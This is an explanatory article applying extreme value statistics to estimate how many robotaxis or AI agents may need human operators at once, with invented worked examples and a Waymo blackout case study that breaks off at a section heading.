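# Extreme value methods for bounding how many AI instances need human help at once

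## Oversight load and the models used to bound it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values of a varying quantity rather than typical ones. Hydrologists use it for floods, insurers for claims, and engineers for the forces a structure must withstand. They usually want to estimate how high something could go over a long period from a much shorter record. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that has to last 100 years on a coast with ten years of measurements.

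Companies that run many copies of an AI system have a problem of the same form. Driverless taxis and software agents work alone most of the time, but occasionally one gets stuck and needs a person. A small staff can look after a large fleet as long as too many don't get stuck at once. The company needs enough people on duty to handle the largest number that will ever be stuck at the same time, which may be larger than any number seen so far.

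### Instances, requests and load

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, such as one robotaxi or one software agent. Counting software instances, unlike counting cars, requires a convention. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance of a chatbot as roughly one chat session, so two people using the same chatbot have an instance each. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly defines an agent instance as the running software and model together with their own state, memory and history, so a copied agent is a new instance.

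An *intervention request* occurs when an instance needs a human answer or action before it can continue. At the robotaxi company Waymo, the car makes the request. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer specific questions from the driving software rather than watching the vehicles continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice.

The *oversight load* is the number of instances waiting for or receiving human help at the same time. Staffing depends on this number because one person can help only a limited number of instances at once. In the control centre described in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a remote operator handles one vehicle at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide vehicles remotely past road works, presents data suggesting that one alert operator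 can handle several requests in parallel, within limits.

Suppose a small fleet sends six requests on Monday morning and six on Tuesday morning, and each takes one operator five minutes. Monday's requests arrive every ten minutes from 09:00 to 09:50, so the load never goes above one. On Tuesday, two requests arrive alone, at 09:00 and 09:50, and the other four arrive at 09:20, 09:21, 09:22 and 09:23. Tuesday's load from 09:20 on is as follows.

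| Tuesday | 09:20 | 09:21 | 09:22 | 09:23 | 09:25 | 09:26 | 09:27 | 09:28 | 09:30 | 09:35 | 09:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load with four operators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Load with one operator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both mornings contain thirty minutes of work. On Monday, one person can handle it without keeping anyone waiting. On Tuesday, the fourth vehicle waits twelve minutes for the same person, and it would take a staff of four to avoid any wait. The lower row also shows that the load depends partly on staffing, because requests pile up when there are few operators. A record from an understaffed centre therefore reflects both the fleet's needs and the centre's slowness, and an analyst has to separate the two before using the record to plan for a different number of staff.

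*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated truck fleets whose need for remote drivers varied over the working day. Vehicles could queue whenever there were fewer remote drivers than trucks.

The number of instances that need help at once can far exceed the average. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates how many remote operators the United States would need if automated vehicles did all its driving. It assumes that each vehicle needs help once per 397 hours (the rate at which Waymo's software disengaged in California in 2018) and that each request takes five minutes. A standard call-centre formula for the probability that a caller has to wait then gives 19,072 operators, working in shifts, for the whole country. Boston has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at an average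 moment, and at Goodall's rates about 31 of them would need help at once. If a government lockdown stopped them all, all 147,000 would need help at once, which is more than seven times the number of operators in the national workforce. Yet those extra requests would add less than 5% to Boston's total for the year. A cause that makes many instances need help together is called a *common shock*.

### What a bound has to state

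The oversight load can never exceed the number of running instances, so fleet size is a certain upper bound, but staffing to it defeats the purpose of automation. Goodall points out that with one operator per vehicle, the only cost advantage over a driver in the seat would be the lower wages from outsourcing. By comparison, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) plots one operator per vehicle as a benchmark for a taxi fleet, and by 1,000 vehicles the required staff is no higher than that benchmark even in the least favourable case. For software, the bound itself may change, since a running agent can start further agents.

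Any useful bound is lower than the fleet size, so the load can exceed it. A *credible upper bound* is a load level given with its chance of being exceeded, the period it covers and the confidence in it. An example is "With 90% confidence, the chance that the load goes above 60 at any time next year is at most 5%." The 5% allows for an unlucky year, which could happen even if we knew exactly how the load behaves. The 90% reflects the uncertainty of an estimate made from a limited record, since another record of the same length from the same fleet would have given a somewhat different estimate. Coles remarks that the uncertainty of an extreme level can matter as much to a design as the level itself, because small changes in a model can have very large effects when it is extrapolated.

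All of this requires a record of loads, and the public has none for robotaxis. In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that it had asked seven American companies how often their remote staff step in, and that all seven refused to disclose it. Without the companies' logs, an outsider cannot fit any of the models below to a real fleet.

### Block maxima

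Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, in *Modelling Time Series Extremes*, name two approaches as the most common for *stationary* data, meaning data from a process whose probabilities do not change over time. The older approach divides the record into periods of equal length, such as days, and keeps the highest load in each, called the *block maximum*.

Bounding the peak load requires special theory because small errors in estimating the distribution of load per minute become large errors over many minutes. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the load in any one minute is at most $z$. If minutes were independent, the load would stay at or below $z$ for $n$ minutes with probability $F(z)^n$. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, that probability is 87% if $F(z)$ is 0.9999 but 49% if $F(z)$ is 0.9995. Ordinary estimates of $F$ from the bulk of the data are not precise enough to distinguish those two values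 reliably.

Leonard Tippett, who worked for the British cotton industry's research association, noticed that the strength of a thread depends on its weakest fibres (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024, *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*). In 1928, he and the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out which distributions the extremes of a long series can follow, and Boris Gnedenko gave the rigorous version in 1943. The resulting Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of $n$ independent observations from one distribution, shifted and rescaled suitably as $n$ grows. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges to a limit other than a single fixed value, that limit belongs to one family, whatever the original distribution was. The central limit theorem is the similar, more familiar result for averages, with the normal curve as the limit.

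The family is the *generalized extreme value distribution*, or GEV. Under it, the probability that a block maximum is at most $z$ is

$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location $\mu$ says roughly where the maxima lie and the scale $\sigma > 0$ how widely they spread. The *shape parameter* $\xi$ governs how fast the probabilities of still higher values fall off. When $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $G(z) = \exp\{-\exp[-(z-\mu)/\sigma]\}$.

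The GEV family is the only possible limit because the maximum of several block maxima is itself the maximum of a longer block. For example, the highest load of a year is the highest of its twelve monthly maxima. So if maxima over long blocks have a settled form, the maximum of several such maxima must have the same form, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only GEV distributions have this property, a theorem that Coles states without full proof and then uses in an informal proof of the limit result. The property also lets an analyst fit the model to daily maxima and calculate the distribution of the yearly maximum. If the daily maximum follows a GEV with parameters $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$, and the days are independent, the maximum over $k$ days follows a GEV with the same $\xi$, scale $\sigma k^{\xi}$ and location $\mu + \sigma(k^{\xi}-1)/\xi$ (for $\xi = 0$, the location is $\mu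 + \sigma \ln k$).

Longer blocks make the limiting distribution more likely to approximate the block maxima well, but they leave fewer maxima to fit. Daily cycles also affect the choice of block length. Using hourly blocks would mean fitting one distribution to maxima from both the quiet of 03:00 and the evening rush. Day-long blocks each contain a whole cycle, although weekends may still differ from weekdays.

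### Peaks over a threshold

Block maxima waste data because they keep only the largest observation in each block. With daily blocks, the method discards the second-highest load on the worst day of a 30-day month, even if that load was higher than the 29 other daily peaks it keeps. The alternative is to choose a high threshold $u$ and keep every observation above it. Each of these is an *exceedance*, and the model describes how far it exceeds the threshold.

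The theorem behind the method bears the names of Pickands and of Balkema and de Haan. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, presented it as a way to estimate the probabilities of future extremely large observations. In words: if the maxima of a distribution have a GEV limit, then the amounts by which observations pass a threshold have a limit of their own as the threshold rises, again a single family. The converse holds too, as Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, explain, so that a distribution suits both methods or neither. This second family is the *generalized Pareto distribution*, or GPD. For an excess of $y > 0$ above the threshold,

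$$H(y) = 1 - \left[1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma_u}\right]^{-1/\xi}$$

is the probability that the excess is at most $y$, again where the bracket is positive, and for $\xi = 0$ it becomes $1 - \exp(-y/\sigma_u)$. The shape $\xi$ is the same number as in the GEV. The scale changes with the threshold, and the link between the two models is $\sigma_u = \sigma + \xi(u - \mu)$.

The GPD says how far an exceedance goes and nothing about how often one occurs, so the method needs a rate as well. If exceedances arrive at random, $\lambda$ of them a year on average, the probability that the load stays at or below a level $x > u$ for a whole year is

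$$\exp\left\{-\lambda\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

This is again a GEV, with its parameters written differently. Smith and Weissman conclude that the choice between the methods often depends on taste or on what data exist.

Choosing $u$ involves the same compromise as choosing a block. Above a suitable threshold, the average excess should change linearly with $u$ and the estimate of $\xi$ should stay roughly constant, so analysts plot both against $u$. The plots can be hard to read. In a daily rainfall series that Coles analyses, the pattern seemed at first to settle only above 60, but just six days exceeded that, so he used a threshold of 30.

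### Three kinds of tail

A negative $\xi$ means that the tail has a ceiling, at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$ in the GEV. Smith and Weissman rework an old analysis of 92 yearly flood maxima at Hartford, Connecticut, and get a $\xi$ of about −0.26, which puts the ceiling at 33.2 feet. The highest flood in the record reached 30 feet. Coles also found negative values for winter cold at Wooster, using daily minimum temperatures. They ranged from −0.29 to −0.41, depending on the threshold and on how he grouped neighbouring cold days.

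With $\xi = 0$ there is no ceiling, and the tail falls off exponentially, so the typical excess over a high threshold does not depend on where the threshold is. The wait for the next telephone call works the same way when calls come in at random. Someone who has already waited ten minutes can expect to wait as much longer as someone who has just started waiting. The normal distribution also belongs here, so adult heights, which roughly follow it, are another example.

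A positive $\xi$ gives a tail that falls off as a power law, so a new record can be far larger than the previous one. Insurance claims behave like this. Among 393 claims by an oil company that Smith and Weissman describe, the largest made up 26% of the total cost and the ten largest made up 55%. Coles estimated $\xi$ at 0.27 for daily movements of the Dow Jones share index, with a standard error about as large as the estimate.

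Oversight load cannot exceed the fleet size, which strictly rules out a power-law tail that continues forever, but this limit can be so far above the recorded loads that the data show no trace of it. Shi, Cator and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Distributions of Peak Loads for Non-residential Customer Segments*, found that a positive $\xi$ best fitted the peak loads of large electricity customers, even though their grid connections also have finite capacity. A fitted $\xi$ describes the tail over the range of recorded loads and, with luck, some way past it. If the fitted curve assigns probability to loads above the fleet size, the analyst should truncate it at the fleet size.

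### Return levels and return periods

Engineers usually report a fitted model as a *return level*, which is the level that the quantity exceeds on average once in a stated period, the *return period*. More exactly, the 100-year return level is the one that the yearly maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. For a yearly chance $p$, solving the GEV formula gives

$$z_p = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left\{\left[-\ln(1-p)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right\}.$$

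In a threshold model, the level that the load exceeds once in $m$ observations is $u + (\sigma_u/\xi)\left[(m\zeta_u)^{\xi} - 1\right]$, where $\zeta_u$ is the share of observations above the threshold $u$. When exceedances cluster, the formula uses $\zeta_u$ times the *extremal index*, a number between 0 and 1 whose inverse is the average cluster size.

A fleet whose yearly maximum load follows a GEV with invented values $\mu = 40$ and $\sigma = 5$ illustrates the effect of the sign of $\xi$.

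| Shape | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi = -0.2$ | 49 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| $\xi = 0$ | 51 | 63 | 75 | none |
| $\xi = 0.2$ | 54 | 78 | 115 | none |

The three models differ by five instances at ten years, and a short record could easily fail to distinguish them, but at 1,000 years one estimate is almost twice another.

If years are independent, the load has a 63% chance of passing the 100-year level at least once in 100 years, though people often take that level to be safe for the whole period. The chance of no exceedance is 0.99 in a single year, and therefore $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, over 100 years. The chance of exceedances in two or more different years is 26%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of getting through a period without an exceedance can rely on the 100-year level for about five years ($0.99^5 = 0.951$), before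 allowing for error in the estimate.

Coles notes that a "1,000-year level" is meaningful only if conditions stay the same, and he thinks it more realistic to speak of a level with a given small chance of being exceeded in any one year under current conditions. Every robotaxi fleet will change within a decade, so the yearly chance is the only sensible reading for oversight load.

### What the theorems and the extrapolation need

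Coles concedes that extending a model to levels nobody has observed takes a leap of faith, but he argues that applications demand it and that these models have no serious competitor. The extrapolation depends on five conditions.

1. A limit exists: the shifted and rescaled maxima must settle down to some distribution, which Pickands says happens for all common continuous distributions, though loads are whole numbers and fit the theory less neatly.
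2. Dependence is weak: high loads at widely separated times must be nearly independent, while neighbouring ones may be related.
3. The process is stationary: the probabilities must stay the same throughout the record and throughout the period that the bound covers, so a larger fleet, new software or a new city can break the condition.
4. The record is representative: it must contain every kind of event that is able to set the future maximum.
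5. The block is long enough, or the threshold high enough, for the limiting formula to be a good approximation to the data.

The theorems do not require instances to be independent of one another, because they concern the series of loads over time. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, and common shocks violate that assumption. But five hundred vehicles that stop because of one software fault produce a load of 500, just as 500 unrelated requests would. Such shocks can make the tail heavier, and a model can represent a heavy tail if the record contains enough of them.

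The danger is that the record may contain no such events. Boston's logs could show loads around 31 for years without a lockdown, and the fitted model could match every one of those years perfectly. Checks of fit only test whether the model agrees with the record, so they can't reveal what the record is missing. The fourth condition therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the fleet could fail.

How much a violated condition matters is partly an empirical question. Shi and colleagues assume that a customer's peak falls at one of a fixed set of times, that loads at those times are independent, and that they scale with total consumption in a set way. They state that none of these assumptions is strictly correct, but justify the model by its performance, which they could test on the peaks of many customers. An operator with a single fleet gets only one annual maximum each year, and could wait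 decades to learn that a 100-year level was too low.

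## One year of records and a ten-year bound

This worked example uses an invented fleet and invented data. The fleet's operator has logged the highest number of waiting instances in each of 10,000 consecutive hours, or about 417 days. The threshold is 40 waiting instances, and 100 of the hourly peaks exceed it. A GPD fitted to those 100 excesses has a scale of 5 and a shape of 0.1. The operator wants a bound for the next ten years and assumes that conditions will stay the same.

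The analyst estimates the scale and shape by maximum likelihood, the usual method, choosing the pair of values under which the 100 observed excesses would have been most probable.

### From the fit to a ten-year level

An hourly peak passes the threshold $u = 40$ with probability $\zeta_u = 100/10{,}000 = 0.01$. If it does, the GPD gives the chance that it also passes some higher level $x$. Multiplying the two gives

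$$P(\text{load} > x) = \zeta_u\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right]^{-1/\xi}.$$

The load passes the $m$-hour return level once in $m$ hours on average, so at that level the probability must equal $1/m$. Dividing both sides by $\zeta_u$ and raising them to the power $-\xi$ leaves $1 + \xi(x-u)/\sigma_u = (m\zeta_u)^{\xi}$, and therefore

$$x_m = u + \frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[(m\zeta_u)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

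Ten years have 87,600 hours, so the expected number of exceedances in that time, $m\zeta_u$, is 876. Since $876^{0.1} = 1.969$, the ten-year level is $40 + 50 \times 0.969$, or about 88.

With these parameters, the highest load in 10,000 hours would typically be around 70. The last 18 or so instances of the bound are therefore extrapolated and depend heavily on the shape $\xi$. The next table keeps the scale at 5 and changes only $\xi$.

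| Shape | Level passed once in 10,000 hours | Ten-year level | Level with a 5% chance of being passed in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 58 | 65 | 71 |
| 0 | 63 | 74 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 88 | 122 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 151 | 333 |

If exceedances are independent, the load will more likely than not pass its ten-year level within ten years, so the last column gives the level it has only a 5% chance of passing in that time. For that level, the expected number of exceedances over the ten years has to be 0.051 rather than 1 (because $e^{-0.051} = 0.95$), so 876 in the formula becomes 876/0.051, or about 17,000. This raises the fleet's level from 88 to 122.

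Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values*, applied the same return-level formula to hourly counts of attacks on a honeypot, a decoy network set up to attract attacks. Their data resemble a fleet's log quite closely. But their five records covered 18 to 80 days and they predicted only 24 hours ahead, whereas the invented operator is looking ahead almost nine times the length of its record.

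### The standard error of the shape

For $k$ independent exceedances, the large-sample standard error of the estimated shape is

$$\text{SE}(\hat\xi) = \frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With $k = 100$ and $\xi = 0.1$, the standard error of the shape is 0.11. Within one standard error, the shape ranges from −0.01 to 0.21, and the ten-year level from 73 to 115 if the scale stays at 5. A 95% interval for the shape runs from about −0.12 to 0.32. The tail has a ceiling only if the shape is negative, so a year of data is not enough to tell whether there is one. Even a clearly negative estimate would be weak evidence that the fitted ceiling will hold, since temperatures in the Pacific Northwest passed fitted ceilings in 2021.

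Those ranges are somewhat too wide because they assume the scale stays at 5. If the analyst raises the shape, the best-fitting scale falls, since both parameters are fitted to the same 100 excesses. The covariance matrix in *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) implies a correlation of −0.67 between the two estimates for this fleet. With the scale adjusted, a shape of 0.3 gives a ten-year level of roughly 130 rather than 151, and a shape of −0.1 gives roughly 70 rather than 65.

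Combining the errors in both parameters gives the ten-year level a standard error of about 16 instances. Uncertainty in how often exceedances occur adds little to this, because a count of 100 exceedances has a standard error of about 10, which moves the level by only one instance.

### Profile-likelihood intervals

The textbook 95% interval for the ten-year level is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 57 to 120. The lower end is too low to be plausible, because the fitted model implies about five hours above 57 in the 417 days on record, and the load should pass the ten-year level only once in ten years. The upper end is also too low, because the interval is symmetric even though data like these rule out low values of the ten-year level much more firmly than high ones.

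A profile likelihood avoids the problem by testing each candidate level directly. Take 120. Rearranging the return-level formula gives the scale that each shape needs in order to produce a ten-year level of 120:

$$\sigma_u = \frac{\xi\,(120 - 40)}{876^{\xi} - 1}.$$

The scale must be 8.3 if the shape is 0.1, and 4.5 if the shape is 0.25. The analyst tries every shape, keeps the pair that fits the excesses best, and records its log-likelihood (the logarithm of how probable the data are under that pair). The analyst then does the same for every other candidate level. The 95% interval contains all levels whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall best. The 1.92 is half of 3.84, the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 5% of the time.

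The fleet in this example is invented, so there are no individual excesses to use with this method. As a rough substitute, we can treat the log-likelihood as quadratic in the shape and the logarithm of the scale. This gives an interval of about 67 to 140 instances, which extends 21 below the estimate and 52 above it.

Intervals from real data can be just as lopsided. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, analysed daily rainfall at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela between 1961 and November 1999, using 142 exceedances of 27 mm. They estimated the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% profile interval from 109 to 247 mm. A more elaborate version of the method, meant to correct small-sample errors, gave an interval from 120 to 261 mm.

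In December 1999, just after the record ended, about 911 mm of rain fell on that coast in three days, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. An earlier fit to the yearly maxima up to 1998 had implied a return period of about 18 million years for such an event, though more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures.

The same quadratic approximation can also give a credible upper bound from the fleet's fit. The best estimate of the level with a 5% chance of being passed in ten years was 122 instances. To be 90% confident that the chance is no more than 5%, the operator has to raise the level to roughly 215. The difference of more than 90 instances comes entirely from having only 100 exceedances.

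### Choosing the threshold

We set the threshold at 40 to balance the number of exceedances against the risk of fitting ordinary hours. A lower threshold would give more exceedances and a smaller standard error. If the GPD held down to 30, the fleet would have had about 930 exceedances of that level, and the standard error of the shape would fall from 0.11 to 0.036. But many of those extra hours would be ordinary busy ones, and the theory justifies a GPD only for high excesses. If the ordinary hours follow a different curve, including them would distort the estimate of the tail, and the small standard error would not show this. With a threshold of 50, only about 16 exceedances would remain, fewer than the 20 or so that Belzile and Davison (2026) take as a minimum in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*.

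The usual plots of the average excess and the estimated shape against the threshold are called the mean-excess plot and the parameter-stability plot. If a GPD holds above $u$, the average excess over a higher threshold $v$ is

$$\text{mean excess over } v = \frac{\sigma_u + \xi(v-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

The analyst looks for the lowest threshold from which the first plot is straight and the second flat, allowing for error.

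That allowance can be larger than the trend in the plot. For the invented fleet, the mean excess should rise from 5.6 at a threshold of 40 to 6.7 at 50. The average at 50 comes from 16 exceedances and has a standard error of about 1.9, so a plot from one year of data could easily slope down instead. The points on a stability plot also share most of their data, so neighbouring estimates move together, which can look like stability. Belzile and Davison add that a flat stability plot does not guarantee a good fit, and recommend checking the fit in the upper tail separately.

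Their review covers more than 40 procedures, many of them attempts to automate the choice of threshold. They applied most of them to summer rainfall at Padova from 1878 to 2016, a record with 3,311 daily totals over 2 mm. Fourteen methods based on the GPD and its extensions chose thresholds from 13.6 to 53.1 mm, which left from 663 down to 34 exceedances. The estimated shapes ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the 100-year levels ranged only from 108 to 125 mm, because changes in the scale offset much of the change in the shape. Another group of methods, most of them using an estimator that assumes a power-law tail, gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 mm.

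The agreement within the first group is encouraging, but Padova has 139 summers of data and the target was a 100-year level. The fleet's target lies far outside its record, where the scale parameter compensates less well for the shape parameter. In most data the bulk of the distribution also merges gradually into the tail, so, as Belzile and Davison point out, there is no correct threshold. A sensible operator would report the ten-year level at several thresholds, because an interval computed at a single threshold leaves out the uncertainty in choosing it.

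Loads are whole numbers, which adds a small complication. Under the fitted model, about 18 of the 100 excesses lie between 0 and 1, and a log would record each one as a peak of 41. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, show that several common models for counts, including the Poisson, do not meet the conditions of the GPD theorem. They propose a discrete version, which gives each whole number the probability that a GPD gives to the interval between that number and the next. In their simulations, it beat the ordinary GPD when there were many ties and otherwise performed about the same. The two versions converge as the scale grows, so the correction matters more for a small fleet with a scale of 1 or 2 than for a large one.

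### When exceedances come in clusters

One event can cause several high hourly peaks, so the 100 exceedances amount to fewer than 100 separate pieces of evidence, although the analysis so far has counted them as 100. If an outage, a storm or some other common shock lasts from 10:00 to 14:00, the log might show peaks of 52, 61, 58 and 44, which are four exceedances from a single event.

Suppose clusters contain four exceedances on average, so the fleet had 25 independent events. The extremal index, $\theta$, is then $1/4$. If a whole cluster gives no more information about the tail than a single hour, $k$ in the standard-error formula is 25 instead of 100, and the standard error of the shape doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. In practice, the later hours of an outage add some information, so the true standard error is between these two values.

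Clustering also changes the return level. For a long stationary series, the chance that the highest of $n$ hourly peaks is at most $x$ is about $F(x)^{n\theta}$, where $F(x)$ is the chance that a single peak is at most $x$. The maximum of $n$ dependent hours therefore has about the same distribution as the maximum of $n\theta$ independent ones. *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (2008) uses this result for river floods. In the return-level formula, $m\zeta_u\theta$ replaces $m\zeta_u$. Youngman (2020) gives this form in *evgam*, which describes software that fits these models.

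For the fleet, 876 becomes 219 and the ten-year level drops from 88 to about 76. The load still exceeds 88 in one hour per ten years on average, but such hours arrive four at a time, so an episode that gets above 88 comes only once in 40 years. An operator who plans for bad episodes should use 76. (This assumes that clusters are as large at a load of 80 as they are at 40, which 25 events can't establish.)

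Clustering lowers the best estimate of the level with a 5% chance of being passed in ten years from 122 to 105. But it also leaves only 25 independent events instead of 100, which raises the level that gives 90% confidence from roughly 215 to roughly 280. An analyst who overlooks the clusters overestimates the level but is far too sure of the estimate, and so sets the cautious bound too low.

The operator first has to decide what counts as a cluster. A common rule ends a cluster after a set number of consecutive hours, called the run length, at or below the threshold. The number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances, here 25/100, estimates $\theta$. A bad morning rush and a bad evening rush on the same day are two clusters if the run length is two hours, but probably one if it is twelve. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* develops tests for whether a given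 threshold and run length suit the data.

The traditional next step is to keep only the highest exceedance of each cluster and fit the GPD to those peaks. According to *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007), this method is most suitable when clusters are short, clearly separate and preferably have a physical meaning. When clusters are large or hard to tell apart, the method wastes much of the information. The paper's example is share returns, where one turbulent period can last for months.

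The alternative is to fit the GPD to every exceedance, include the extremal index $\theta$ in the return level calculation, and correct the standard errors for dependence. Fawcett and Walshaw (2006) found that keeping only cluster peaks biased the results under every declustering scheme they tried, whatever the type of tail. In further simulations, Fawcett and Walshaw (2012) found that using all the exceedances gave more accurate and more precise return levels, as long as $\theta$ was estimated appropriately. For the fleet, this would mean using all 100 hours, and the standard error for the shape would be somewhere between 0.11 and 0.22.

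### How much data would be enough

By the standard-error formula, a standard error of 0.05 in the shape requires $k = (1.1/0.05)^2 = 484$ independent events. The fleet produces 25 clusters per 10,000 hours, so it would need more than 19 records of that length, or about 22 years of data. Even then, a 95% interval for the shape would run from 0 to 0.2, which corresponds to ten-year levels from 67 to 88 if the scale is held at 5. If all exceedances were independent, five and a half years of data would give the same standard error.

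No robotaxi fleet will stay the same for 22 years. Observing more instances is a faster way to collect events, but pooling data from several cities only helps if their loads have the same distribution and their bad days don't coincide.

Published estimates of the necessary sample size vary widely, mostly because researchers have asked different questions. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, asked when a fit stops being biased. They simulated the weather of an idealised planet covered entirely by ocean, combined data from independent locations into a series of nearly 13,000 years, and cut it into slices of 10, 30 and 100 years. They fitted a GEV to the yearly maxima in each slice and compared the results with a fit to the whole series. For rainfall at one latitude, the fit to a typical ten-year slice underestimated the return level for all return periods beyond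 about ten years. The bias disappeared between 30 and 50 yearly maxima, depending on the variable and the latitude.

Averaging the fits from many short records did not help, because each fit had the same bias. An operator with one year of data from each of twenty similar cities would therefore do better to fit one model to all the data than to average twenty separate fits.

An unbiased estimate of the shape can still be imprecise. For a GEV with a shape near zero, the standard error of the shape is about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ maxima, so 40 maxima give 0.11, the same as the fleet's 100 exceedances when they are independent. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses a much stricter rule of thumb, under which a distribution with $p$ parameters needs on the order of $10^p$ independent observations. The three-parameter GEV would then need about 1,000 maxima, which would reduce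 the standard error to 0.02, and the two-parameter GPD would need about 100 exceedances. However, the rule ignores how far the analyst wants to extrapolate, which matters a great deal.

*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a US National Academies report on the extreme rainfall that dams must withstand, starts by setting a precision for the return level itself. The standard error should be at most 12.5% of the level, so that a 95% interval is no longer than half the estimate. The National Academies' published code includes an example based on rainfall in Berkeley, California, with a shape of zero. Estimating the 10,000-year level to this precision in that example takes roughly 340 yearly maxima. The number rises with the shape and the return period, and estimating a ceiling takes far more data than estimating even a very rare level.

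In a threshold model, the same calculation gives a number of exceedances instead of years. If exceedances happen once in ten years, the record must be ten times as long as for yearly maxima. The National Academies still prefer thresholds for the rarest rainfall, because the worst storms may be of a type that doesn't occur every year, and yearly maxima would mix them with milder types. A fleet has the same difficulty if its worst days come from rare outages and its other busy days come from rush hour. A threshold high enough to exclude the rush hours may leave only a handful of outages in the record.

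All these formulas rely on large-sample theory, and 25 clusters is a small sample. In simulations with 20 to 50 observations, Belzile and Davison found that GPD fits tended to underestimate the shape and overestimate the scale. These errors partly offset each other, but the fits still tended to underestimate extreme events far into the tail, which could lead to too few staff.

More maxima do not help if each comes from too short a block. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) checked this by refitting with blocks longer than a year. The estimated shape did not change consistently for the hottest day of the year, but for the coldest day at high latitudes it was larger with longer blocks. The invented operator could take 417 daily maxima from the log and report a standard error of 0.03. Most of those maxima would come from unremarkable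 days, which would bias the estimate, and the standard error would not include that bias.

### Bounds without a tail model

The operator can also avoid choosing a distribution. Suppose something has not happened in $n$ independent periods. If its chance per period were $p$, the probability of it never happening in those periods would be $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So with 95% confidence, the chance per period is at most $3/n$. This is called the "rule of three", and it also applies when the event is exceeding the highest value in the record.

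Suppose the fleet's highest load in 417 days of records was 70. Hours are not independent, but days may be nearly so, in which case the 95% upper limit on the chance of a load above 70 is about 3/417, or 0.7% per day. At that rate, the load would exceed 70 on about 26 days in ten years. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of passing 70 in ten years is at most 5%, the operator would need about 584 years of records without a load above 70. A tail model gives a bound from fewer records by assuming a formula for the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. Both methods need a stationary process and a representative record.

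An even simpler argument uses only ranks. If $n$ past periods and the next one are interchangeable, each is equally likely to contain the highest load, so the next period sets a record with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 417 days of data, the chance that the fleet sets a record the next day is 1 in 418. The chance that the next $m$ periods include a new record is $m/(n+m)$. An operator who staffs for the highest load in those 417 days therefore has a 90% chance of seeing a higher one in the next ten years (3,650 days), whatever the shape of the tail. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 190 years of data.

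## Waymo's remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The calculations for the invented fleet assumed a representative record. That assumption became a problem for a real fleet on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune, that was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Waymo's robotaxis kept driving, met dark traffic lights over a large area, and sent so many requests for help that the remote staff fell behind. Cars stood at intersections waiting for answers, and the company suspended its service that evening.

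Most of what outsiders know about the event comes from the answers that Waymo (2026) filed on 30 January with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers.

### Confirmation requests

A Waymo car can cross an intersection with dead signals by itself, treating it as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, the software first sends a remote agent a confirmation request to verify that it is safe and appropriate to go, and the car waits until an agent answers. Waymo chose this design so that a car whose software has low confidence does not enter an intersection when it shouldn't. On an ordinary day, agents answer promptly and the wait causes little disruption.

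Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, traces the confirmation rule to the company's early deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo was revising it to suit the current size of the fleet. With more cars following the same rule, each dark signal could produce many more requests.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

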